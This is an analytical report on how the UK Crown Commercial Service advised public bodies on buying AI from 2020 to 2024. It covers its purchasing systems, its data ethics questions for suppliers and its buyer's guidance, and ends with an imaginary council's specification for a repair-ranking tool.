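# The Crown Commercial Service's guidance for public buyers of artificial intelligence

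## Early 2020: why a purchasing body was asked to advise on AI ethics

The Crown Commercial Service (CCS) was the UK public sector's central purchasing body from 2014 until 1 April 2026. It then combined with commercial teams from the Cabinet Office to become the Government Commercial Agency (GCA), according to the GCA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). From 2020, CCS advised public bodies on buying artificial intelligence: ethics questions to put to suppliers, a short general guide for buyers, instructions for its own AI purchasing system, and articles, talks and webinars. Much of that advice is based on documents that other parts of government wrote.

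AI was a small part of the work of the Crown Commercial Service (CCS). CCS dealt in "common goods and services", which many organisations need, from locum doctors and laptops to police cars and electricity. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2019/20* (2020) records more than 18,000 customers a year, including ministerial departments, councils, health and education bodies, and charities. They spent £18.1 billion through its agreements in 2019/20.

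### How a public body buys through CCS

CCS vetted suppliers and agreed standard terms with them. A public body then placed its own contract with one of those suppliers, usually by one of the following routes.

A framework agreement is an umbrella agreement with a list of suppliers. Under the rules of 2020, no supplier could join the list once the agreement had started, and the agreement normally ran for four years at most, according to the Government Commercial Agency's *What is a framework?*. Some frameworks allow a direct award, which is an order placed without a competition. For example, a school that needs thirty laptops can choose the listed supplier that suits it best and order them.

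A dynamic purchasing system (DPS) is an electronic list that suppliers can join at any time. The Government Commercial Agency's *What is a Dynamic Purchasing System in procurement?* recommends DPSs for fast-changing fields such as AI. Buyers can filter the list by service. For example, a council that wonders whether software could take over part of its finance work can filter for suppliers that offer design services.

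In a further competition, suppliers already on an agreement compete for a buyer's contract. The same council sends its finance brief to every supplier on the shortlist, scores the bids against criteria announced in advance, and signs with the winner. The Government Commercial Agency's *Buy through further competition* advises buyers to allow at least several weeks. Further competition is often one of several ways to buy through a framework, but it is the only way to buy through a DPS.

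CCS decided which suppliers got onto a list and what standard terms they accepted, while the buyer wrote the requirement, chose the award criteria and carried the risk. If the buyer didn't think to ask how a model reaches its conclusions, the question could only come up in CCS's entry conditions.

### What the Committee on Standards in Public Life asked for

The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) asked CCS to act on ethics. The Committee dates from 1994, and its first report set out the seven principles that apply to everyone in public office. The Committee thought three of them, openness, accountability and objectivity, were especially vulnerable to AI. Its blog post *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), published on the same day as the report, 10 February, said that government was failing on openness because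 outsiders found it extremely difficult to learn where public bodies used the technology.

Officials can explain a model's decisions only if someone designs the system early on to produce explanations. But the Committee's evidence indicated that most public bodies would hire outside companies to build and run their AI. These bodies would have to settle the design questions in the tender and contract, or leave them to the supplier.

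Officials and suppliers both told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that tenders and contracts did not typically contain ethical provisions, and that people tended to think about ethics midway through development, if at all. Ian O'Gara of the consultancy Accenture said that ethical standards were "definitely not part of the procurement process". No count of tenders backs up these accounts, but they are fairly believable because buyers and sellers described their own practice in the same unflattering way.

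The Committee's remedy, Recommendation 5, was for government to use its purchasing power to make companies address public standards. Government should consider ethical provisions early and write them explicitly into tenders and contracts. The Committee also wanted ethics to carry a weighting in the evaluation, so that a company with a record of taking ethics seriously would score higher than one without.

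Contract terms also mattered because a supplier may cite commercial confidentiality when a public body asks how an algorithm works. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at the University of Winchester, told the Committee that contracts should as standard give the public body rights of access and include source code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the code.

The Committee had already asked for ethical standards in outsourcing contracts in 2014 and 2018, and the government had not formally responded to the 2018 recommendations.

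In Recommendation 6, addressed only to CCS, the Committee on Standards in Public Life said that CCS should build practical tools into its specialist AI agreement, which was already in development, to help public bodies find AI products and services that meet their ethical requirements. CCS also ran the Digital Marketplace, an online catalogue of technology suppliers that handled about a quarter of the public sector's purchases of common technology, by the Cabinet Office's estimate. To advertise there, companies filled in a tick-box questionnaire that did not cover ethical standards. The Committee called this a missed opportunity and pointed to Canada, which kept a register of responsible AI companies. It also suggested that the marketplace could classify products by features such as explainability. CCS officials told the Committee that they wanted the marketplace to play a more active role.

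The word "their" in recommendation 6 means that buyers were expected to know their own ethical requirements before CCS helped them search. A public body that has never thought about those requirements gets little from such a tool, so recommendation 6 depends a good deal on recommendation 5. CCS later answered to the Committee for both in a letter from its chief executive, Tse (2023).

### The Automation Marketplace

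In March 2020, within weeks of the Committee's report, CCS opened the Automation Marketplace. This DPS replaced a Cabinet Office contract for robotic process automation, which is software that carries out clerical steps as a person would. The official notice (Crown Commercial Service, 2020) gives a value of £100 million and an initial term of two years. The marketplace opened with 20 suppliers, according to *CCS launches automation marketplace* (Say, 2020). CCS had published the notice on 17 February, one week after the report, so most of the design must have predated the Committee's recommendations.

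A new declaration required any supplier whose product used AI to state that it understood certain ethical guidelines for public sector AI and would follow them. Those guidelines did not exist yet. The Crown Commercial Service announced that they were being developed and that suppliers must follow the Data Ethics Framework in the meantime.

The Data Ethics Framework is the UK government's set of principles for using data responsibly in the public sector. *Selling AI to the UK Public Sector* (2021), a supplier briefing, lists the framework's overarching principles as transparency, accountability and fairness. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which CCS was waiting for, explained that the framework was needed because public servants were analysing more data with more powerful models and had to be able to use the results responsibly.

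The principles are largely about what public servants should do, which makes them awkward for a software company to sign up to. The Committee had also just complained that three sets of principles were in circulation (these, the OECD's, and a set known as FAST SUM) and that public bodies might not know which to follow.

Niall Quinn, CCS's technology director, said that the declaration would help public bodies to easily identify AI products that meet their ethical requirements, which is nearly the wording of recommendation 6. But if every AI supplier on the list has made the same declaration, it cannot help a buyer choose between them. It does work as a condition of entry, and a buyer can cite it if a supplier later behaves badly. CCS also seems to have done little to promote it to buyers. CCS's slides for its webinar of 26 March, *Automation Marketplace DPS* (2020), explain the filters, the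 contract and the competition, but do not mention the declaration.

The Crown Commercial Service (CCS) opened a dedicated system for buying AI, the AI DPS, that autumn. When planning it, CCS wrote that it had no existing offering directly for AI, only limited access through agreements such as this one.

### The Guidelines for AI procurement

The UK government published the missing guidance, *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), on 8 June 2020. The Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, developed it with the World Economic Forum, the Government Digital Service, the Government Commercial Function (the civil service's network of procurement staff) and CCS. CCS's work was closely linked to the guidelines. According to *AI*, an article in the trade magazine Health Business, the same project team was developing the future AI DPS while it wrote them. The World Economic Forum describes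 a UK pilot in which the Food Standards Agency took part.

The intended readers are central government departments. Other public bodies "may also follow" the guidelines, which leaves the councils, schools and hospitals among CCS's customers free to ignore them. At the front are ten considerations:

1. Fit the purchase into a wider strategy for adopting AI.
2. Make decisions in a diverse team that combines subject knowledge, commercial skill, engineering and data ethics.
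3. Assess the data before the procurement starts.
4. Weigh the benefits and risks, and state the public benefit in the tender documents.
5. Talk to suppliers early, small ones included.
6. Choose a suitable route to market, and describe the challenge instead of a specific solution.
7. Plan for governance and information assurance, so that people can scrutinise the system throughout its life.
8. Avoid "black box" algorithms and dependence on one vendor.
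9. Look at technical and ethical limitations when evaluating bids.
10. Plan for the whole life of the system, with repeated testing, training and support.

(The PDF edition prints the fourth heading a second time above the tenth item, which can confuse anyone who looks it up there.)

The rest follows a purchase through four stages: preparation and planning; publication; selection, evaluation and award; and contract implementation and ongoing management. Most of the detail is about the first two stages, which come before any supplier has bid.

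In the problem statement, the buyer describes the challenge, the users' needs and the performance it requires, and lets suppliers propose the technology. It should also explain why it considers AI relevant and stay open to alternatives. The UK government recommends asking "how could AI technologies potentially benefit us?" instead of bending a problem to fit an AI solution. That is sensible, though the question is already slanted towards AI. The slant is deliberate, since one stated aim is to use government's purchasing power to spur the growth of AI in the UK. The Committee had wanted to use the same power to raise standards. The two aims can coexist, but a buyer under pressure to adopt AI will notice that growth comes first in the list of ten.

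Data architects and data scientists should examine the available data before the buyer goes to market, because there is no point in discussing an AI purchase without data. If a thorough check is too difficult, the buyer makes one a requirement of the tender. The buyer lists the data's known flaws in the invitation to tender and asks bidders how they would deal with them. It may also release data to bidders during the competition, provided that they all get the same data at the same time and the release complies with data protection law. The guidelines refer to principle 3 of the Data Ethics Framework for proportionate use of data. This advice suits a model that a supplier trains or adapts on the buyer's own records better than a product that arrives already trained.

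**Impact assessment.** This begins at the design stage. It covers:

- user needs and public benefit
- effects on people and on the economy
- consequences for existing systems and procedures
- data quality and bias
- unintended consequences
- costs over the system's whole life

The buyer agrees a mitigation for each risk, sets "go/no go" points where appropriate, and revisits the assessment at those points or whenever the design changes substantially. The buyer cannot complete the assessment before the purchase because it does not yet know exactly what it will be buying.

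The Committee on Standards in Public Life had wanted an assessment to be mandatory before any machine learning system went live, and it wanted public bodies to publish the results. It also did not want a body with a stake in the project to set its own questions, a practice one expert described as letting departments "mark their own homework". The guidelines recommend an assessment but do not require one, and the buyer runs it with no duty to publish the results.

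The UK government treats explainability together with lock-in, where a buyer cannot leave its first supplier. Explainability is how well people can understand how a system reaches its decisions, and the buyer should make it a design criterion. In the tender, the buyer asks which techniques the model uses, how the supplier selects variables, where the training data came from and what the model's limitations are. It can also require an independent audit. The guidelines cite principle 6 of the Data Ethics Framework here, on transparent and accountable work. The commercial argument is that the buyer avoids lock-in if other suppliers can also interpret the outputs, because one of them can take over the system later.

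This seems only partly right. A rival that understands the outputs still lacks the code, the trained model and the right to use either. The practical protection comes from measures the guidelines add more tentatively, such as open standards, royalty-free licences and an early decision on who owns new intellectual property. The guidelines are milder than Oswald on trade secrets. They acknowledge that suppliers may not want to disclose how a product works and ask for an arrangement that is fair to both sides, but they don't mention escrow or a standard right of access.

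When evaluating bids, buyers look for evidence of good practice, such as an internal approach to AI ethics with examples of its use, or tests of the model under varied conditions. They should not expect a fully detailed plan, because the system will change as work proceeds. Once the contract is running, the supplier and the buyer continue to test the model for accuracy, keep logs that an auditor can follow from training to deployment, and prepare for the end of the system's life.

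After reading all this, a procurement officer would know what to ask about but would still have to write the questions. The guidelines refer readers to the World Economic Forum's materials for worked examples of how to evaluate bids. They do not suggest how many marks ethics should carry, although the Committee had wanted a weighting. That autumn, CCS began to supply its own wording in the documents for the AI DPS. One of them, a letter of understanding for suppliers in the Crown Commercial Service's *RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Dynamic Purchasing System* (2020), cites the Committee's report as its basis.

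## Autumn 2020: the AI purchasing system and its questions for suppliers

The AI DPS, reference RM6200, is a list of AI suppliers that almost any public body in the UK can buy from. The Crown Commercial Service (2020) invited suppliers to join on 5 August 2020. Eligible buyers included government departments, police forces, NHS bodies, hospices, national parks and parish councils. CCS expected them to spend £25 million in the first year and £50 million in the second, according to its *Buyer Needs*, the part of the application pack that describes what suppliers must provide.

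Official sources disagree about when the system opened. The Crown Commercial Service's *Dynamic Purchasing System (DPS) Needs*, also in the pack, lists 3 September 2020 as the planned opening date for buyers. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021) also gives September as the launch date. But CCS's chief executive later gave the date as December 2020, in a letter published with an update from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2024). December is probably a mistake, because CCS invited buyers to a webinar on 27 October when it announced that the system was live.

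### From filters to contract

Suppose a council wants software that ranks housing repair requests by urgency. Someone in its procurement team registers on a website (the pages are headed "Supplier registration", but buyers use them too), logs in and chooses from four filters:

- **Scope of engagement:** discovery, in which a supplier helps the buyer to understand what AI could do for it; licensing, customisation and support; or an end-to-end partnership that covers both.
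- **Type of AI:** AI applications, augmented decision making, data and analytics, virtual assistants and chatbots, or medical AI technology.
- **Medical AI technology:** screening, diagnosis, augmented decision making, or improving system efficiency.
- **Sector:** blue light (the emergency services), central government, devolved administrations, health, local government, or not-for-profit.

If the council chose licensing, augmented decision making and local government, it would get a list of the suppliers that selected all three when they applied. The law firm Fieldfisher pointed out in *Selling AI to the UK Public Sector* that CCS did not define the types of AI any further. One company might class its repairs tool as an AI application and another might class a similar tool as data and analytics, and the council would miss both. The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence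 (AI)*, the buyer's page for the system, encourages buyers to talk to the market before they use the filters, which should catch some of these mismatches.

None of the filters on the AI DPS covers ethics, although the Committee on Standards in Public Life had suggested classifying products by features such as explainability. Buyers can search for chatbots but can't narrow the search to explainable ones, so they have to raise ethics later, in the competition.

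The council exports its list as a spreadsheet with contact details. The list is valid for two working days, because new suppliers can join at any time and a competition that leaves out an eligible supplier could breach procurement regulations. A buyer that misses the deadline has to run the search again, so the council needs to finish its specification and questions before it exports the list.

The council then invites everyone on the list to bid, using its own tendering software or CCS's free tool. Suppliers have at least ten days to reply. The council evaluates the bids and signs a contract of up to four years with the winner, which pays CCS 1% of what it charges. The documents available to buyers include a "Buyer guide v2", a template for mandatory yes/no award criteria and a template of data ethics questions.

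### The data ethics questions

The Crown Commercial Service's *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers* is a list of "screening questions" that a buyer could add to an invitation to tender "where there is an ethical dimension". CCS did not define "ethical dimension", so the buyer decides whether its tender has one. The repairs tool clearly does, since a bad ranking could leave a family without heating in January. But a busy council could easily see the tool as office software and leave the questions out.

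The questions fall under eleven headings, starting with purpose. The supplier describes which part of the problem its product addresses, whether the product is off the shelf or custom-made, and what techniques it uses. The supplier also explains why the use of AI is "both necessary and proportionate". A good answer would compare the repairs tool with something simpler, such as a fixed rule that puts gas leaks and broken heating first, and show how much better the tool does. Suppliers are unlikely to argue that a buyer doesn't need their product, so the council should prepare its own answer.

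Another question under this heading is whether the supplier's data is sufficient in "relevance to the data available", which makes little sense as written. CCS presumably meant relevance to the problem, but it used the same words in the letter that suppliers sign.

Under consent and control, the supplier provides evidence of "legally sound and ethical consent" for its use of data. Public bodies often rely on their legal duties and powers, rather than consent, to handle personal data, so a careful supplier would give the legal basis for each use. The supplier also describes the level of human decision-making at critical points. The council needs to know who can overrule the ranking, what information they see, and whether they have time to review it properly.

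The privacy and cybersecurity questions cover protection of the data, internal and external threats, and testing. A strong answer would deal with attacks particular to AI, such as tampering with the training data, as well as ordinary hacking. CCS also included a question here about case studies, including how earlier customers interpreted the system's output. The question is oddly placed but useful, because the council could learn whether repairs staff elsewhere used the ranking as advice or simply followed it.

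Two of the questions cover explainability. In the first, the supplier describes its capabilities for explaining outputs in a way that is "understandable to a non-expert audience". A supplier could answer by describing its staff and software without explaining any output. The council would learn more from a sample explanation, such as the one a tenant would get if the model ranked their repair low.

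The second question is whether the supplier would allow independent third-party audits and, if not, why not. A "yes" is of little use until the contract settles who pays, how often an auditor can come and what the auditor can see. Audits matter because a clear explanation can still be wrong. The council might tell a tenant that the age of the boiler decided the ranking when the model had relied mostly on the postcode. The tenant could not discover this, but an auditor with access to the model might.

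On bias, the supplier identifies the limitations of the data, explains how it will check for bias, and says what it will do if it finds any. Past repair records show who complained, not who had the worst damp, so a model trained on them could rank tenants lower if they rarely complain or struggle to do so in English. In a good answer, the supplier would recognise this, compare the model's errors across groups of tenants, and state how large a gap would lead it to change or withdraw the model. By contrast, the supplier's process for ensuring that developers adopt "an ethical mindset" would be very hard to mark, because almost any company could write an answer that sounds good.

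The supplier must also report which variables contributed most to a result. This requirement is reasonable for a model that uses a table of data about homes and repairs, but it is much harder to meet for a chatbot built on a large neural network, even though chatbots have their own category on the AI DPS.

Under "concept drift", the supplier explains how it will stop the service from drifting "from its intended purpose or outcome". In machine learning, the term usually means a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, which makes an unaltered model less accurate. For example, a model may have learned that older buildings have more heating failures, and the pattern disappears once the council replaces their boilers. CCS's wording is closer to function creep, as when the council starts using the repairs ranking to identify troublesome tenants.

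Both problems deserve a question. The template's question about the usual kind of drift is under lifecycle management, where the supplier explains how it will maintain the system's accuracy over time. A buyer that selected only the "concept drift" question could miss it.

The interoperability question covers open standards and other standards for security, coding quality, safety or testing. Under due diligence, the supplier describes its product's architecture, including any components from other companies or open source projects, the data each component uses and how its output was validated. This is one of the template's more probing questions, because a company that licenses a model from someone else may not know what data went into it. The supplier would then have to say so, and the council would have to decide whether it could accept that answer.

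For auditability, CCS wants a list of the supplier's tools, algorithms and data, an explanation of how it builds and validates models, and logs that run from modelling to implementation. These records are adequate if an outsider could use them to trace a past ranking to the model version and data that produced it.

Lifecycle management also includes training for the buyer's staff and ease of use for people without training. Under the agreement's terms in *Buyer Needs*, the supplier must meet the buyer at least once a year to explain how it provides the service, and must hand over the documentation that the buyer needs to understand and provide the service after the contract ends. The only question under the last heading, skills, is how the supplier will assess the skills, qualifications and diversity of its team.

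### Using the template

A buyer would have to edit this template before sending it to suppliers. The requests for documentation on the algorithms, for the model-building method, and for the training data and main variables each appear twice in almost the same words. Other items are instructions to the buyer, such as to "make clear in your invitation to tender" that monitoring and feedback matter, and to establish with the provider how to monitor the model after deployment. CCS may have assembled the questions from guidance for buyers without rewriting all of it.

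The bigger gap is in evaluating the answers. The template has no scores, weights or model answers, although the Committee had wanted ethics to carry a weighting, and CCS didn't mark any questions as more important than others. Excluding repeats, there are more than thirty questions, which is a lot for a small company to answer in ten days and for a council to mark if a dozen companies bid. A buyer without a data scientist would probably have trouble telling whether an answer on bias was good or just well written.

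Still, the questions are much more specific than anything the Committee had found in tenders earlier that year. They also reached at least one reader abroad. NIST, the US standards agency, has copies of the template and the letter of understanding in its files. In 2021 it asked for comments on its planned framework for managing AI risks, and Susan von Struensee probably submitted the copies that August, since hers is the only entry in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* marked as supplying "source documents".

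### The letter of understanding and the "baseline ethical standard"

In May 2021 the government replied to the Committee's recommendations on procurement. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said that setting up the AI DPS had included "establishing a baseline ethical standard that suppliers must meet" before they could join. CCS's chief executive repeated this in 2023.

That standard is hard to find in the entry conditions. The pass/fail list in the Crown Commercial Service (CCS) pack has no test of AI ethics. CCS could reject an applicant that lacked an equality and diversity policy, a basic certificate from Cyber Essentials (a government-backed security scheme) or at least £1 million of public liability insurance. It also checked credit scores and how promptly companies paid their own suppliers, and required applicants to accept a general code of conduct.

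Suppliers did have a data ethics letter of understanding to sign, which Fieldfisher told them was a required part of the application. Its contents overlap heavily with the questions. For example, the supplier "should be able to describe" its approach to bias, its protection of data and the level of human decision-making. The Crown Commercial Service presented these requirements as an example that it or the buyer might develop further. A supplier that won a contract might also have to show how it had followed the Data Ethics Framework.

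A supplier that signs the letter acknowledges that it will bid only where it is willing to deliver the ethical as well as the technical side of a tender, but this applies only "where a Buyer has stated that there is an ethical dimension". If the council treats its repairs tool as office software and states nothing, the promise has no effect on that tender. Whatever the buyer states, suppliers also agree to continue meeting government standards as these develop, and to cooperate with CCS on performance measures for data ethics if CCS requires it, though the letter does not commit CCS to using such measures.

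The specification in the Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer Needs* is a little stronger. Suppliers must comply with the buyer's requirements on AI ethical standards, although this again depends on the buyer having some. The specification also says all public bodies "should use" the *Guidelines for AI procurement* for contracts under the AI DPS, though the guidelines themselves only say that bodies outside central government may follow them. The technical standard with "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in its label, ETSI TS 103 645, is actually a cybersecurity standard for consumer devices connected to the internet.

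The requirements for health products are much easier to check. If software counts as a medical device, the supplier must register it with the medicines regulator and obtain a CE mark, which then showed that a product met European safety rules. NHS deployments must also follow named standards for clinical risk. A hospital buying software to read scans can ask for the certificate, but the council has no equivalent to request.

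"Baseline ethical standard" therefore seems too generous a description. Suppliers made a promise, partly conditional on what the buyer wrote, and nothing in the entry conditions shows that CCS tested whether they could keep it. The government's example of the standard was the Data Ethics Framework, which has a simple scoring system. Project teams use the scores to find where they need to do more work, and there is no pass mark for companies.

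The government also said little about the Committee's request for ethical provisions in tenders and contracts. Its reply described the *Guidelines for AI procurement*, including their advice to carry out equality impact assessments alongside data protection ones, and called CCS the "ultimate implementers" of the guidelines. The government did not commit to making ethical provisions compulsory, and CCS left the decision to each buyer.

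### What CCS told buyers at the launch

CCS held a webinar for suppliers in September 2020 and scheduled one for buyers in October. Maija Banks, who managed AI and automation at CCS, wrote an article for Health Business. She highlighted the advice in the *Guidelines for AI procurement* to start from a problem and plan for the system's whole life, and their reminder that the buyer's own people would ultimately be responsible for whether the product succeeded.

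Banks wrote that the ethical requirements applied to "all suppliers on the agreement". Suppliers had to show that outputs could be explained to non-experts and set out the level of human decision-making. She did not mention that the buyer first had to state an ethical dimension. A hospital manager who read the article could reasonably have concluded that CCS had already dealt with ethics.

The Crown Commercial Service's *Artificial Intelligence Dynamic Purchasing System (DPS)* (2020), a set of slides dated 26 November, ends with five considerations. Buyers should understand how their organisation's data is structured, start with a problem statement, consider whether they need AI, focus on benefits, and think about the whole life of the procurement. The advice to consider whether AI is needed is better than the question in the *Guidelines for AI procurement* about how AI could benefit the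 buyer, because it allows for the possibility that the buyer doesn't need AI.

A buyer should probably decide whether it needs AI before it uses the AI DPS, where every supplier sells AI or advice about it. CCS recommended discovery services to organisations new to AI. But if a council pays a company to find out whether AI would help with repairs, the company may hope to sell it the software afterwards, and in an end-to-end partnership the same company does both. The council could protect itself by buying the discovery work separately and asking for at least one option without AI.

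The examples in the slides were flood prediction for the Environment Agency, solar forecasting for National Grid, and IBM's automatic highlights from Wimbledon. The solar system was 33% more accurate at forecasting a day ahead. Flood and solar forecasting raise few questions about consent or unfair treatment, and tennis highlights don't affect who gets a public service. On a slide about social value, CCS connected AI with the need to reduce bias in decisions that affect citizens, but none of the examples showed a buyer putting the data ethics questions to a supplier.

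The slides also listed two other ways to buy AI. CCS used G-Cloud for off-the-shelf cloud software and Spark for newer and more experimental technology. CCS had written the questions and the letter for the AI DPS. If the council found its repairs tool on G-Cloud, it could still copy the questions into its own paperwork, provided it knew about them.

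## 2022 to 2024: one buyer's guide for every agreement that includes AI

In September 2022 CCS proposed to replace the AI DPS and the Automation Marketplace with a single framework agreement, reference RM6201. According to Crown Commercial Service's *AI and Automation* (2022), a notice to suppliers, the agreement would be worth £200 million over four years and would become the recommended way for central government departments to buy all their AI and automation. Other public bodies could use it too. The proposed agreement had five lots, or divisions: AI consultancy, research and support; augmented decision making; automation; natural language processing (software that handles written or spoken language); and imaging and computer vision.

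The two existing agreements were due to expire in March 2023, according to UKAuthority's *CCS plans AI and automation procurement framework*. The Crown Commercial Service (2022) planned to go to market in January and start the new agreement in July. In October 2022 techUK, the technology industry's trade association, hosted an event for possible suppliers. The agenda included the Data Ethics Framework and the government's standard on algorithmic transparency.

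On 31 March 2023 CCS put the agreement "on hold until further notice" while it reviewed how to make its future agreements simpler to buy from and reduce the overlap between them, according to Crown Commercial Service's *AI and Automation*. This is a slightly odd reason to stop a project that would have merged two overlapping agreements, although RM6201 would also have overlapped with Big Data and Analytics, a framework that CCS recommended to buyers in the meantime. CCS seems never to have restarted the work, and the announcement of the pause was still online in September 2025. It kept the older systems open instead. The AI DPS now runs until 23 February 2029, according to the Government Commercial Agency, and its notice (Crown Commercial Service, 2023) lists a value of £400 million, twice that of the planned framework.

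The hold probably affected how closely CCS checked AI suppliers. *Data Analytics & AI. Enabling Public Sector delivery*, a set of CCS slides by Steve Taylor from about early 2024, contrasts the "rigorous evaluation" of suppliers on most frameworks with the "basic supplier compliance checks" on a DPS. CCS never published what RM6201 would have tested on ethics, so buyers may not have lost much there. But they were left with the lighter checks, and with AI spread across many agreements.

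### Tse's letter of November 2023

In July 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life began asking what had become of its 2020 recommendations. CCS's chief executive, Simon Tse, replied on 16 November in the letter that accompanied the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology update. On recommendation 5, about ethics in tenders and contracts, Tse cited the *Guidelines for AI procurement* and a forthcoming Generative AI Framework. CCS had worked on the framework with the Cabinet Office and the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which set digital policy for government. Tse then listed four things that CCS intended to do:

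- review the terms of the AI DPS and other technology frameworks, to make sure that they suited AI purchases
- write AI guidance for buyers, for any agreement under which they might buy generative AI or AI-powered tools
- write guidance on the use of AI in procurement itself, by buyers and by suppliers that use it in their bids
- work with the Cabinet Office's commercial policy team on guidance or a Procurement Policy Note (PPN), a notice that tells public bodies how to apply procurement policy.

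None of the four had a deadline.

In the reply on recommendation 6, about tools to help buyers find ethical products, one sentence begins "we said in our report that more could be done" to help public bodies, and ends "which has not been done". The report was the Committee's, so this reads as the Committee's assessment rather than an admission by CCS. Perhaps the Committee had sent CCS a draft to respond to, and CCS left the wording in. But Tse sent the letter without disputing the point, and in the next sentence offered the planned guidance for buyers as the answer to it.

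The Committee on Standards in Public Life (2024) published its follow-up report on 6 March. The report repeats CCS's account of the AI DPS and its baseline ethical standard, but leaves out the puzzling sentence and the four promises. The Committee described the report as a summary of the replies, not an assessment of policy, so the omission doesn't mean the Committee was satisfied.

### The general buyer's guidance

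The second promise led to the *Buyer's Guidance* from Crown Commercial Service (CCS), a short document subtitled "Supporting the procurement of Artificial Intelligence via CCS agreements". It is undated, but it cites a PPN of 25 March 2024, so CCS must have finished it after that. Its download page has a number close to that of a CCS news article of 24 July 2024, which suggests that it went online that summer. Anyone can still download it from the Government Commercial Agency's *Buyer's guidance* page by giving their contact details and joining the mailing list.

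CCS wrote the guide to supplement the separate instructions for each agreement. It refers buyers first to existing guidance on procurement, and then to guidance on ethics. The part on ethics links to the data ethics questions from the AI DPS, so a buyer using another agreement can now find them. But CCS overstates what the questions do when it calls them a checklist for suppliers to follow that "will mitigate bias". They are questions for a buyer to ask, and a supplier can answer a question about bias without reducing bias.

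The guide then gives advice on specifying requirements, followed by routes to market. CCS gives eight examples of agreements that cover AI. Three are DPSs (the AI DPS, the Automation Marketplace and Spark), and five are frameworks for things such as cloud computing and back office software. G-Cloud is not among them, although it appears in similar lists by Taylor and on a later web page, Crown Commercial Service's *Artificial intelligence*. The guide's only sentence on running the competition refers buyers back to the instructions for their chosen agreement and gives no help with marking answers on ethics.

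The last part covers changes in the market, regulation and policy. CCS lists the "Online safety bill" among the relevant laws, although Parliament had already passed it as the Online Safety Act 2023. CCS had probably reused older text without checking it, though the mistake would harm few buyers of AI.

### The twelve points

The Crown Commercial Service gives buyers twelve points for drafting requirements, whether AI is the main purchase or a minor part of it. Each point is one line long and includes no reasons.

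1. Start with the problem statement. A buyer that begins with "we need an AI tool" has already ruled out cheaper answers, and will struggle to tell later whether the purchase worked.
2. Highlight the data strategy and requirements. Suppliers need to know what data exists, who controls it and where it can go. Otherwise the buyer might sign a contract and then discover that it has no right to share the records the model needs.
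3. Focus on data quality, bias and limitations. If a supplier finds the gaps after signing, it may charge extra to fix them. It may also never find them, and train the model on bad records.
4. Stress the need to understand the supplier's approach to AI. The buyer's staff will have to defend the results to the public, and it is much easier to get an explanation from a company that is still trying to win the contract.
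5. Consider how to avoid switching costs. These are the costs of leaving a supplier, such as moving the data, retraining staff and rebuilding connections to other systems. They grow with every year of use, so the buyer should negotiate its exit before it signs.
6. Apply the Data Ethics Framework and the checklist. This is where consent and human control come in, since the other points barely touch on them.
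7. Mention any integration with other technology or services. A model that can't exchange data with the buyer's existing software may leave staff copying its results by hand.
8. Consider ongoing support and maintenance. Somebody has to keep testing the model's accuracy and pay for the repairs.
9. Consider the data format, and give suppliers dummy data where possible. Dummy data consists of invented records with the same structure as the real ones. Bidders can check that their software reads it without seeing anybody's personal details. It rarely has the errors and biases of real records, though, so a good result on dummy data is weak evidence that the model will be accurate.
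10. Provide guidance on the budget, to take account of hidden costs. CCS's wording is unclear, but it presumably wants buyers to state what the budget has to cover. A low licence fee can hide charges for cleaning data, integration or heavy use.
11. Consider intellectual property rights, and who will hold them if the supplier develops new software. A buyer that neglects this could pay for a product to be built and then have no right to pass the code to its next supplier. CCS mentions only new software, but the same problem arises with a model that a supplier has trained on the buyer's data.
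12. Consider acceptable liabilities and the appetite for risk. The buyer decides which errors it can live with and who pays for the rest. If it asks for unlimited liability, small suppliers may not bid; if it asks for none, it bears every loss itself.

Most of these points have a counterpart in the ten considerations at the front of the *Guidelines for AI procurement*, but liability does not. The UK government also suggested there that buyers could mask or aggregate sensitive data before sharing it, or use synthetic data instead. For more help with specifications, CCS refers readers to the part of the guidelines about evaluation and award. This looks like the wrong part, because its own summary places specifications under publication.

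### An illustrative specification

Suppose the council with the housing repair requests uses the twelve points to write its specification. The council and its figures are imaginary, and the numbering below matches the points above.

1. The council has 12,000 homes and receives about 36,000 repair requests a year. Staff read them in order of arrival. Last winter, 8% of urgent requests waited more than two days for someone to read them. The council wants staff to see every urgent request within four working hours, and will consider bids that do not use AI.
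2. The winning supplier will have access to five years of repair records, about 180,000 in all. It must keep them in the UK and use them only for this contract.
3. The urgency codes changed in 2023, staff often filed damp under "other", and tenants who speak little English report fewer repairs. Bidders must explain how they would deal with each flaw.
4. Bidders must describe how their system ranks requests. For three sample requests, they must also supply the explanation that the tenant would receive.
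5. When the contract ends, the supplier will hand over all records, rankings and logs in an open format within 30 days, at no extra charge.
6. Bidders must answer the attached data ethics questions. Staff must be able to overrule any ranking.
7. The system must exchange data with the council's existing housing software.
8. The supplier will test the system's accuracy every six months, and will report separately on tenants who need an interpreter. From November to March it will fix faults within one working day.
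9. Bidders will receive 500 invented requests in the same format as the real ones.
10. The budget is £150,000 over three years. This has to cover set-up, data cleaning, licences, integration, training and exit.
11. The supplier keeps its existing software. The council owns its data, and it may use anything that the supplier builds or trains with that data, or let another company use it.
12. The council accepts that some minor repairs will rank too high. It does not accept a gas leak in the routine queue, so a fixed rule will send every reported leak straight to the emergency team. The supplier is liable for losses from its own errors, up to £1 million.

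CCS's guide provided the headings, and the council had to find everything else. Item 3 would probably take the most work. The council knows it has 180,000 records, but not whether they are good enough to train a model, and the guide has no method for checking. A simple test would be to have experienced staff regrade a few hundred old requests without seeing the original codes. If the new grades often disagree with the old ones, a model trained on the records will learn the mistakes. Under the *Guidelines for AI procurement*, data specialists should lead such work, but a council may not have any.

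Item 4 has a similar problem, since a clear explanation can still be wrong. The council could test the three samples by changing one fact in a request, such as the age of the boiler, and checking whether the ranking changes as the explanation implies. The guide contains no such test. The closest it comes is a link to a government portfolio of AI assurance techniques, which are ways to check whether a system is trustworthy. The portfolio contains real examples, but the council would have to find a suitable one and adapt it.

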